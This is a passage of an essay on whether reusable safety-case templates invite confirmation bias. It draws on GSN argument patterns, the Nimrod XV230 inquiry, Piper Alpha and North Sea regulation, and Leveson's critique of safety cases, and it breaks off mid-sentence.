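# Do Reusable Assurance Templates Invite Confirmation Rather Than Scrutiny?

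## What assurance cases and templates are, and how a template could mislead

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, it is called a safety case. Engineers in the nuclear, railway, offshore and defence industries have written safety cases for decades, usually because a regulator or customer requires one.

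Few of these documents are written from scratch. The writer may copy from the last project or use a template, which is a nearly complete argument or report with blanks to fill in for each system. Templates save money and let writers reuse experience from earlier projects. But they also contain the conclusion, and most of the reasons for it, before anyone has examined the system. It is an open question whether this leads writers and reviewers to confirm a conclusion they have already chosen or helps them test it.

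In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the British judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of military safety cases. He called documents that assert safety without improving it "paper safety". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) now offer reusable templates for artificial intelligence in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, but they point out that AI systems lack the stable designs and known failure modes on which older safety cases relied.

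### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the pump stops when the motor fails". Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results, analyses, inspections and records of past use. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) reports that the argument is the part writers most often neglect. A safety case may contain hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine into accidents) and leave the reader to guess what they are supposed to prove.

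Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram format meant to fix this. It breaks a top claim into sub-claims and links them to evidence. Engineers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, and a volunteer group in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle, and a reference to evidence is a "solution", drawn as a circle. A "strategy" explains how lower claims support a higher one. Other symbols hold context, justifications, and assumptions (statements the writer deliberately leaves unsupported). A hollow diamond marks a line of argument the writer has not yet developed.

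A small example helps. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, builds a safety case for a pump that delivers insulin to patients. One of its hazards is low blood sugar, which follows if the pump over-infuses, that is, delivers too much. Hawkins does not work out that branch in detail, so the lower levels here are invented:

- Goal: In routine use, the pump does not deliver a dangerous overdose.
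  - Context: the design document for this model; the user guide's definition of routine use; the dose that counts as dangerous.
  - Assumption: The hazard log lists every credible cause of overdose.
  - Strategy: argue over each cause of overdose in the hazard log.
    - Goal: A motor fault cannot keep the pump running. Solution: report of tests with deliberately broken motors.
    - Goal: A user who keys in ten times the prescribed dose cannot start the pump. Solution: results of user trials.
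    - Goal: Insulin cannot run freely through a loose tube. (Hollow diamond: no support yet.)

The hazard log is the running record of identified hazards, their controls and whether each hazard is open or closed. A GSN diagram only lets a reader check at any link whether the lower statements are enough to support the upper one. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and recommends that writers and approvers examine the structure critically to remove bias.

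### What engineers reuse

*Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, observed that safety cases were growing larger and more expensive by the mid-1990s. Engineers were already reusing old ones by cutting and pasting text from one project's safety case into the next. Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997) objected to this method and set out to make reuse systematic. *Safety Case Patterns*, also by Kelly and McDermid, lists what goes wrong with cutting and pasting. The new system's context may differ from the old one's, so that a critical assumption no longer holds. Nobody knows where an argument has been reused, so a faulty one can spread. There is also no place to record why a good argument was good.

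Their remedy, borrowed from architecture and software design, was the argument pattern, a reusable fragment of argument that is smaller than a template and that engineers can build into many cases. A pattern has blanks, such as {Hazard X}, and a written description of its purpose, the situations it suits, the work that remains after applying it, and common mistakes in using it. Writing an argument down in this way was meant to expose its assumptions. They warned that without the description, the result could be "ignorant and inappropriate use".

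Their worked example concerns the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The pattern sorts hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible. Before making any claim, the engineer has to list the hazards and define each class and "disproportionate" expense. The engineer must then support three claims about each tolerable hazard: that it comes unavoidably with some benefit, that the developer has taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive. For an insulin pump, overdose would probably count as tolerable, since no pump that delivers insulin can rule it out altogether. The maker would have to show what a further safeguard would cost and why that was too much, which is hard to do without thinking about the pump itself.

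A template covers far more ground. It supplies the top claim, the strategy, the sub-claims and often the wording, and leaves the writer to add the particulars. Kelly and McDermid said expressly that they did not want to define whole reusable safety cases, so their arguments for patterns do not automatically count in favour of templates. Some engineers do want to go that far, and would have one template serve as the certification standard for a whole class of product. (GSN has a narrower use of the word. There a "template argument" is a pattern with no undeveloped parts, which the writer completes from a table of data so as not to draw the same diagram over and over.)

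A prescribed report format fixes only the headings. Kelly lists typical ones, such as scope, system description, hazards, risk assessment, safety analysis and conclusions. He remarks that a company can have a document called the Safety Case and still have no safety case, because the document lacks a compelling argument. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard for assurance cases defines terms and a top-level structure but likewise sets no requirements on the quality of the content.

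A checklist is simpler still. It is a list of items to tick off, such as "overdose alarm tested" and "user guide reviewed". The person completing it doesn't have to claim that the items together make the pump safe, whereas a template has that claim at the top of the page. A reviewer can challenge a bad argument in a template, but a checklist contains no argument, so the reviewer can only object to a missing item or a false tick.

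### One blank, filled in twice

Almost any template could include the sentence "All hazards in the log are mitigated." The pump's maker would then have to complete it and cite support.

A maker could fill in a template with an uninformative entry such as "See hazard log, issue 4; all entries closed." This may be true, but the support for it is the log's status column, which the maker's own staff filled in. A reviewer therefore learns only that the maker considers the entries closed.

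Here is an informative answer, also invented. Nurses and engineers together listed 23 hazards in the log, using the design and incident reports on earlier pumps. Tests closed 21 of them, and an annex gives the result and pass mark for each. Tenfold keying errors remain open because the confirmation screen missed four of the 50 errors in trials. Nobody has tried the pump in patients' homes. The maker therefore cannot yet assert the printed sentence, and a reviewer can see from the entry what to question.

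The sentence has another problem, which better evidence about the logged hazards does not solve. It covers every hazard in the log, but safety depends on every hazard the pump really has, so safety follows only if the log includes them all. Taken literally, the sentence gets easier to satisfy as the log gets shorter, and with an empty log it is true of any pump.

Hawkins gives such a case. The log in the insulin pump example lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, but omits allergic reaction to the pump's materials, a hazard known from experience with earlier pumps. A maker who had dealt with the three listed hazards could complete the sentence truthfully and still have an unsafe pump. Safety engineers call the missing hazard a defeater, meaning a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, may be false. Hawkins responds by adding the hazard to the log and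 a matching claim to the argument, requiring a separate argument that the team looked for hazards competently, and setting up a scheme for users to report new ones.

### How a template could weaken scrutiny

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of what people already believe or want to show. It does not require dishonesty. Hawkins puts it first among the known weaknesses of safety cases, a criticism most associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A template could plausibly worsen the problem in three ways, though only one is confirmation bias in the strict sense.

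The most direct way a template could mislead is by fixing the conclusion in advance. The template already states that "The pump is acceptably safe", and the writer looks for documents to support it. Every safety case has such a claim at the top, however, with or without a template. Hawkins treats this claim as something to assess, not assume, and developers have sometimes failed to support it. Kelly retells an example from the Sellafield nuclear site. The safety department found hazards in the first design for a new plant that made a convincing safety case impossible, and other serious problems in the second. Only the third design, which took the safety case into account from the start, proved acceptable. So a fixed claim does not guarantee a favourable verdict, but a template also fixes the supporting reasons. If this does harm, writers who use a template should report less unfavourable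 evidence than writers who have the same facts and an open question.

A template also fixes the list of questions, which could mislead even an unbiased writer. It has no slot for a hazard that nobody foresaw. Even the careful pattern that Kelly and McDermid published takes the list of hazards as an input, and the pitfalls they describe don't include leaving a hazard off that list. The sample template in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) already includes the assumption "All system hazards have been correctly identified". The sample is there to illustrate notation, and it does call for a separate argument that the writer has found all the ways in which software contributes to each hazard. Still, anyone who copied it would start with an unsupported answer to perhaps the hardest question in the case. This weakness probably matters most for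 novel systems and least for new versions of familiar ones.

A template could also mislead by making reviewers inattentive. A reviewer who has seen the same paragraph in twenty safety cases may stop reading it, and so miss a wrong model number or an assumption left over from another product. If familiar wording has this effect, reviewers should miss more errors in standard passages than in newly written ones, whatever they think of the system. Asking them to be more sceptical would not help much, because they are not reading the standard passages.

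### How a template could strengthen scrutiny

An unfilled blank in a template is easier to see than the same omission in free prose. Some evidence from argument patterns supports this. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) applied a set of patterns to the software of a driverless off-road vehicle and of an aircraft system. The vehicle's requirements stated that it should keep to its last good path if it lost its satellite signal. They did not state how the software might cause a collision, and the pattern had a place for this. For the aircraft system, the planned tests would compare small units of code with the design specification. The pattern drew attention to a missing step, which was to show that the specification captured the safety properties.

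Both finds seem genuine. However, the group that designed the patterns also ran the studies, and no second team did the same work without the patterns, so it is hard to know what ordinary competent engineers would have caught on their own. The patterns also already had a place for the omitted items. A fixed list can expose a forgotten test but hide a hazard that nobody put on it, and a template might well do both in the same document.

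Reviewers could also learn from repetition where a given kind of argument tends to fail. Someone who has seen ten pump cases rest on the completeness of the hazard log will check the log first. SCSC asks pattern authors to record known pitfalls and the conditions under which a pattern applies, which would pass such knowledge on to newcomers. If an accident then exposed a flaw in the shared argument, regulators could look up every other case that used it, which is very difficult when arguments are reused by cut and paste. These benefits depend on somebody collecting the failures and revising the pattern. Familiarity alone could just as easily lead reviewers to skim.

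Finally, a template can set the acceptance criteria before the results come in. Kelly describes British defence standards under which developers submit a preliminary safety case before any detailed design exists. It lists the main hazards, the targets and the kinds of evidence to come, and gives the regulator an early chance to agree to the approach. The pump's maker would have to state before the trials what share of keying errors the confirmation screen must stop. When four errors in fifty got through, it could not then quietly decide that this was good enough. A team that opens the template only after the product is finished gets none of this benefit. A regulator who has approved the shape of an argument early could also find it awkward to reject that argument later.

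### What the evidence can test

There is little direct evidence for any of the six effects. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins judge the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak, and consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection that deserves study. They also found very few published reports of engineers reusing patterns, mainly because few people publish their experiences. All three work at York, where much of the case for patterns was made, so the criticism comes from insiders.

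As a result, much of the available evidence, including accident inquiries, concerns safety cases in general rather than templates specifically. It can still help assess the effect of a fixed conclusion, because every safety case has one. It is less useful for assessing the effects of fixed questions and skimmed wording. Testing those requires cases in which people demonstrably reused a text, or experiments that compare a template with something else.

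## The Nimrod safety case and the inquiry that condemned it

Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, explains how the Royal Air Force (RAF) lost an aircraft 18 months after its safety case was finished. Most people who worked on the safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, so the inquiry is useful evidence of how a fixed conclusion affects writers and reviewers. This evidence concerns safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave criticised repetitive formats, but he did not include a template in his summary of the accident's causes.

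### The accident

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. Nimrod XV230 joined the RAF in October 1969. On 2 September 2006, it was flying over Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, and had recently refuelled from a tanker aircraft when the crew received fire and smoke warnings almost together. According to Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the pilots turned for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

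Fuel had met a hot pipe in the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a conditioning pack, with more hot ducting, in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. Each change raised the risk of an accident, and Haddon-Cave held that all three played a crucial part in the one that occurred.

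Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it. The RAF's Board of Inquiry worked from photographs and recovered recording equipment, and concluded that fuel had either escaped during refuelling or leaked from a coupling or pipe. Haddon-Cave had newer evidence and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

### How BAE Systems and the ministry made the safety case

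Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had begun by then. Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the Review's figures of nearly four years' work, from April 2001 to March 2005, and a cost of more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave was less precise in his later speeches. In both 2013 and 2017 he dated the outsourcing of the safety case to 2004–05, and in 2017 he also said that the ministry had outsourced it entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers.

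The Review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a different division of the work. BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser throughout. The division matters because ministry staff, not the contractor, made the last wrong decision about the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

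BAE's task was to find and assess the hazards. When it handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of them, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified.

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately hid from them how many hazards remained open. He later recalled that the parties signed the work off in a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who had not been properly briefed, then approved the work without reading any of the reports. Human Factors 101's *A failure of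 leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's description of the ministry's monitoring of its contractor as the "antonym of intelligent".

In the third phase the ministry's team had to "sentence" the outstanding risks, which meant deciding how serious each one was and whether the RAF could accept it. The team classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought this plainly wrong and called the basis for the team's judgements of the outstanding risks "manifestly inadequate". George Baber, the officer who had led the team, gave evidence at the inquest into the deaths. According to a BBC report that a member of a pilots' forum reposted in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he referred to a meeting in August 2004 at which the hazards were categorised, and said that with later knowledge the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly.

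The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods were the most likely to know how the fuel system behaved during refuelling and where it leaked, but they had no part in the safety case. Very few people at RAF Kinloss in Scotland, where the aircraft were based, even knew that it existed.

BAE accepted that it had failed to follow its own procedures properly in its work between 2001 and 2004, and apologised without reservation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* reproduces the apology.

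Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This conclusion is less open to the charge of hindsight than most of its kind, because the hazard, H73, was already in the log with a status that showed the work was unfinished. The Nimrod example therefore doesn't illustrate how a fixed list of questions can leave no room for an unforeseen hazard. A good template is supposed to make gaps like the open H73 entry visible, but the entry did no good because the reviewers were not reading the document.

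### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought those involved had undermined the whole process by assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork for a conclusion they had already reached.

The Nimrod's thirty-year record of safe flight was evidence for this belief, but it could not show that an ageing, modified aircraft was safe in heavier use. The aircraft flew without the conditioning pack for its first ten years and without permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment for its first twenty. The RAF also used the fleet much harder from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, when the aircraft were old and their retirement date kept slipping.

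The record also contained warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was completed, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

An earlier episode shows the same habit before anyone had started on the safety case. In 1998 an RAF review team reported low manning, declining experience and too few serviceable aircraft, and warned that the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safety. The Review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, quotes the notes of a meeting two months later, which dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". This is what confirmation bias would look like, with people discounting unwelcome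 evidence because of who had offered it, and neither a safety case nor a template was involved.

Bias does not explain everything that happened at the handover, because people who hide open hazards from a customer know about the gaps. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that one BAE manager was prepared "to draw a veil over the incomplete nature of the work". According to Haddon-Cave, the quality and completeness of the work did not greatly matter to this manager, because he believed the aircraft was safe whatever the document contained. If so, his belief made the concealment seem harmless to him. The same belief would also explain why the ministry's team and QinetiQ saw no need to check.

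### Twelve shortcomings

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* records that the Defence Secretary had also asked Haddon-Cave to examine how safety cases were compiled more broadly. He named twelve shortcomings and attributed them to "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, a phrase that does not specify how many. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees Britain's civil nuclear sites, reprints the whole list in its guidance for inspectors.

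Eight of the twelve have little to do with how the argument is framed. Safety cases were too long, sometimes to justify an invoice, and their language was obscure. They gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Those for older aircraft often involved little more than digging up decades-old design papers, and they described the aircraft as designed, without its wear and deterioration. Ministry teams routinely hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Operators and maintainers contributed too little, and the cost was out of proportion to the risks.

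The other four bear more directly on confirmation.

Under the heading "compliance only", Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases tended to follow "the same, repetitive, mechanical format". Some consultancies had even given the work to secretaries. He added that such cases tended to tell the customer or designer what they wanted to hear, that the aircraft was safe. This is the closest the Review comes to criticising templates, but it does not show that the format caused the favourable answers. A mechanical format might stop writers from thinking. It is just as likely that people who do not intend to investigate choose the easiest format, and would have given the same answer in a different one.

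Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because they argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining how its hazards might make it unsafe. This criticism is not specific to templates. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two York academics whose views he shared, proposed that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe", and should also state where remedial work is still needed. The new wording alone would probably achieve little, since a writer can be just as determined to show that risks are controlled. Stating the remaining work is more useful, because it gives unfavourable findings a place in the document. Some engineers go further and write a countercase, an assurance case arguing that the system is not safe.

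Audits were another weakness, because auditors tended to examine how people had produced a safety case and not its substance. Such an auditor checks that the hazard log exists, that the right people have signed it and that every section is present, so anyone who completes a standard format will pass. The Nimrod safety case had even less scrutiny, because the ministry's team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work.

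Finally, safety cases were "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opened again. The Nimrod's was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton. An engineer at Kinloss who found a leak could not have compared it with what the safety case assumed about leaks. When people can't consult a safety case, they can't correct it from experience, so it still contains whatever its writers believed when they signed it.

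### Earlier warnings from the railways and from York

Haddon-Cave acknowledged that much of this was not new. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 collision of two trains at Ladbroke Grove in west London. Railway companies also had to produce safety cases, and witnesses told him that the companies wrote them mainly to satisfy the regulations.

Major Holden, a former inspector of railways, told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. He said they might lack skill, or they might believe that their job was only to check compliance with a safety case that someone had already accepted. Hardly anyone asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. His second explanation suggests that a conclusion can become harder to question once a regulator has accepted the argument for it, because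 later reviewers check the railway against that argument without re-examining it.

Cullen also heard that companies relied too much on outside experts. An assistant chief inspector of railways said that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Some senior executives said they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. These were the opinions of experienced witnesses, and nobody had measured whether safety cases written in-house were better. But the railway evidence came from a different industry several years before the Review, which makes it harder to dismiss the Nimrod as one bad project.

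Kelly, whose work on argument patterns had encouraged engineers to reuse good arguments, had published his own warnings in January 2008, nearly two years before the Review. Haddon-Cave thought his article *Are Safety Cases Working?* should be compulsory reading. It described seven traps:

- **The apologetic safety case** makes excuses for a known weakness because redesign would be too expensive or embarrassing.
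- **The document-centric view** treats the finished document as the goal. Kelly called this the biggest trap.
- **The approximation to the truth** leaves out the rough edges of the real argument.
- **The prescriptive safety case** has become routine, and offers a parade of detail in place of a convincing argument.
- **Shelf-ware** is the unopened document that Haddon-Cave also complained of.
- **The imbalance of skills** arises when a project has people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge it.
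- **The illusion of pictures** is the false confidence that large, colourful diagrams give to those who draw and read them.

Kelly's example of an approximation to the truth is a GSN diagram with the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to the hazard log. Kelly objects that the real argument behind this claim, which is almost identical to the one in the insulin pump example, is seldom so simple. The Nimrod case shows how such a claim can go unchallenged. Once the ministry's team had marked H73 as tolerable, a reader who looked only at the category, without asking who had chosen it and on what evidence, would have found nothing wrong.

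In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave warned that GSN could become self-fulfilling because the diagram starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe. He told engineers to make sure that "logic drives the answer, not vice-versa". He had also seen diagrams several yards long, and thought their complexity could mesmerise readers.

In making the first point, he wrongly described GSN as a kind of fault-tree analysis. The mistake does not weaken his warning. If anything, the difference between the two shows why he was worried, since an engineer has to imagine the system failing to draw a fault tree but not to draw a GSN argument. In his summary of the Nimrod case, however, he never blamed a diagram for the failure to deal with H73, so the warning rests on his wider experience of military safety cases.

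### What caused the failure

If repetitive formats were common in the ministry, did one of them cause this failure? The Review offers better support for several other explanations.

Outsourcing is the most prominent explanation for the safety case's failure. The ministry paid a contractor, BAE, to assess the safety of its aircraft, then did not read BAE's reports. BAE had a commercial reason to present the job as finished, and the arrangement kept the crews at Kinloss out of the work. But outsourcing does not fully explain the failure, because the team that judged hazard H73 tolerable belonged to the ministry, had BAE's reports and could have sent them back.

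Cost-cutting helps explain why the ministry gave the safety case too little attention. From 2000 its logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% in five years, while reorganising itself repeatedly and supporting two wars. Baber told the inquiry that he had at times felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of senior oversight above him. Haddon-Cave considered these pressures a significant cause of the loss. He thought they partly explained why Baber and a colleague had neglected the safety case, though he did not excuse the two men. The pressures do not explain the conduct of BAE or QinetiQ, which had their own managers and were being paid to work on the safety case.

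The timing of the safety case may have mattered more than either. Engineers usually learn most from a safety case when they can still change the design, as they could at Sellafield. The Nimrod had been in service for over 30 years, and an unfavourable finding would have meant modifying or grounding aircraft that the RAF was using in Afghanistan and Iraq. McDermid and Kelly thought it counter-productive to reconstruct, decades later, the safety case that somebody should have written when the system was new. For old systems, they recommended looking for hazards, judging whether existing controls were adequate and deciding where to spend money first.

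*The Nimrod Review* dates the requirement for a safety case to 2002, but a website called *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that regulations already required a continuous one, which Baber should have inherited from his predecessors. It also argues that Baber did more than they had by commissioning the work at all, and that Haddon-Cave left out evidence pointing to older failures. The site is openly hostile to the Review, but if it is right, earlier managers deserve more of the blame and the late start was an even more important cause.

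The case against a template is weak by comparison. It would need evidence that wording carried over from another project hid the fire hazard or discouraged somebody from assessing it. The executive summary instead says that BAE did not finish its analysis and misled its customer, the customer and adviser did not read the reports, and the ministry's team then misjudged the risk. Replacing the standard format with fresh prose would have changed none of this. A template might still have made the finished document look more complete than it was, but that is a guess.

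Pennington, who chaired the public inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales, offers a comparison from a much smaller organisation. The outbreak infected 157 people, most of them schoolchildren, and killed one. The butcher responsible had a written hazard plan, as food businesses do. It claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed, and it did not cover the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected the shop did not notice. A butcher's hazard plan is not a safety case, and Pennington does not say how the butcher came to write it. But in both cases the inspectors accepted a document without comparing it with the thing it described, which suggests that the failure does not depend on military contracts or on diagrams.

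### From "Safety Case" to "Risk Case"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He called them "invaluable" if people use them properly to analyse and reduce risks, but warned that they could become a "comfort blanket" for people who would rather not face those risks. He agreed with Cullen that a safety case should be an aid to thinking. Critics of safety cases, notably Leveson, have since drawn harsher conclusions from the Nimrod.

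He recommended keeping the concept but changing who did the work. Each type of aircraft would have a single, concise document, backed by a single risk register. The regulator would own the document and update it throughout the aircraft's life. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. He proposed calling it a "Risk Case" to remind everyone that its purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. His principles formed the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

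Most of these changes address the causes he had found. In-house authors would have no customer to mislead, and crews could have pointed out where the fuel leaked. Only the new name directly addresses the fixed conclusion, and it is probably the weakest change. The ministry's team did consider the risk from H73 and called it tolerable, and it could have made the same mistake in a document called a Risk Case.

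The government quickly proposed changes to the wider institutions. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that on 17 December Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary, told the House of Commons about plans for a military aviation authority, changes to the management of airworthiness and a different relationship with industry. The Military Aviation Authority came into being in April 2010. In 2013 Haddon-Cave said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

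The name "Risk Case" did not replace "Safety Case", which the Ministry of Defence still uses in its guidance for teams that buy and support equipment. The ministry tells these teams that the evidence may include factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information, and that they should preserve it so that others can trace it. It also describes the safety case as the means by which projects apply to its various approving bodies, and tells projects to identify early which approvals they need. This is sensible, but a team whose immediate aim is to obtain an approval still has a reason to look for favourable evidence, and "historical" evidence had persuaded people that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer would need to check whether the history covers the equipment in its present condition and use.

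The Office for Nuclear Regulation now gives its inspectors more explicit advice. It warns them about safety cases that reflect a "good news culture", in which writers play down difficulties or postpone them to a future action plan. It tells inspectors to expect people to treat a plant as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. It also warns about unsupported assumptions that reappear as facts later in a safety case.

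The same guidance allows a safety case to use a general template for a small set of top-level claims, and standard, reusable arguments to link them to the claims beneath. But it warns that a detailed structure can give an illusion of rigour unless somebody challenges it and compares it with the real plant. Some operators had introduced software for drawing structured arguments to improve their safety cases, and found this unproductive because their staff had not understood what the arguments were for. Inspectors should therefore ask whether the evidence matches the real world and whether the writers have dealt with relevant counter-claims.

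## Offshore oil: safety cases in the North Sea and copied spill plans in the Gulf of Mexico

Oil companies have had to write safety cases for British waters since 1993, and engineers have argued ever since about whether this made the North Sea safer. That argument is about safety cases in general, with little about templates. The clearest example of reused text comes from the Gulf of Mexico, where five companies filed almost the same oil spill response plan, though these plans were not safety cases.

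### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, leaking gas condensate exploded on Piper Alpha, a large production platform in the North Sea. The fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a system of written work permits to prevent this kind of mistake, but staff had not been following it properly.

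Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion, and had missed obvious deficiencies. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) quotes Cullen's opinion that their inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety". Cullen blamed a shortage of inspectors and poor guidance, but he also doubted whether this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety. The department was also responsible for promoting the oil industry.

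The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that every operator should submit a safety case for each of its installations. His report also led to responsibility for offshore safety passing to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work. Operators would now have to explain how they controlled their hazards, so the regulator no longer had to find every fault by sampling equipment.

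Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote the Cullen inquiry's recommendation that the safety case should "demonstrate" that the operator has identified the major hazards and provided appropriate controls. The inquiry itself therefore fixed the conclusion from the start, but Cullen evidently expected that a company would have to investigate its platform before it could demonstrate this.

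### What the regulator does with a safety case

Under regulations made in 1992, a company had to show HSE that its management system was good enough to comply with safety law, and that it had reduced the risks from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable, or was going to. HSE's specialists assessed each safety case and decided whether to accept it. As HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains, nobody could lawfully operate an installation after November 1995 unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

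This gives the regulator a good deal of power before acceptance and much less afterwards. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in Aberdeen, point out that acceptance lasts for the life of the installation. From then on the regulator can comment only on material changes and on failures to follow the safety case. Companies must update the document, every five years according to Steinzor, but the problem still resembles the railway inspector's complaint to Cullen about auditors and paper trails.

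Thompson and Taylor also report that safety cases have grown, some to more than 800 pages, partly because each must be self-contained and satisfy specialists in many subjects. The regulations require details of lavatories, skylights and rest rooms as well as the controls on fire and explosion. The number of regulations rose from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. The two consultants think that safety cases were once used to challenge the design of an installation but have drifted towards ticking boxes, which they call "at best ill-advised and at worst dangerous".

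The regulator has published 19 guides for its specialist assessors, most of them titled "template", on subjects from diving to corrosion. A company can read these guides and write its safety case to match. Thompson and Taylor ask that safety cases describe the management system the workforce actually uses, not one "described to meet the needs of the assessment templates". If they are right about what companies do, a reviewer's template can mislead as easily as a writer's, because an assessor would find every expected item and learn little about the platform.

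They also reject a standard format for the safety case itself, such as the one published by the International Association of Drilling Contractors, because filling in a predefined template could become a tick-box exercise. This is the opinion of two experienced people, who give no example of it happening.

One company complained to HSE's researchers that it had to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Copying the description of the design would have been reasonable, and perhaps better than asking a tired engineer to rewrite a correct one. It would have been less reasonable to copy what was written about the maintenance, the crew or the wells the rigs were drilling. A template could separate the two kinds of content, but only if its writer had thought about what could safely be copied.

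### Leveson's argument against safety cases

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The presidential commission that investigated criticized the American system of prescriptive regulation, in which the government specifies equipment and procedures. According to Hopkins's *Explaining "Safety Case"*, the commission recommended an approach based on the risks of each facility, as in Britain and Norway.

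Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had advised the commission. Many people were telling it that safety cases would solve the industry's problems, so she read what she could find about them and came out against them. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" to mean only an argument that a system is safe. She does not object to a final report on the work a company did to meet prescribed requirements.

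In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people can always find evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. Even an unsafe platform has plenty of working valves and years without an explosion. Because of confirmation bias, she argues, people asked to prove that a system is safe will look for this kind of evidence.

Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, says that reviewers suffer from the bias too. Review is also difficult in practice if each company may choose its own form of argument, because the regulator then needs experts in every form. Leveson recalls a European regulator who told her that the systems he certified had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the applicants' probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations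 were reasonable, he had no answer.

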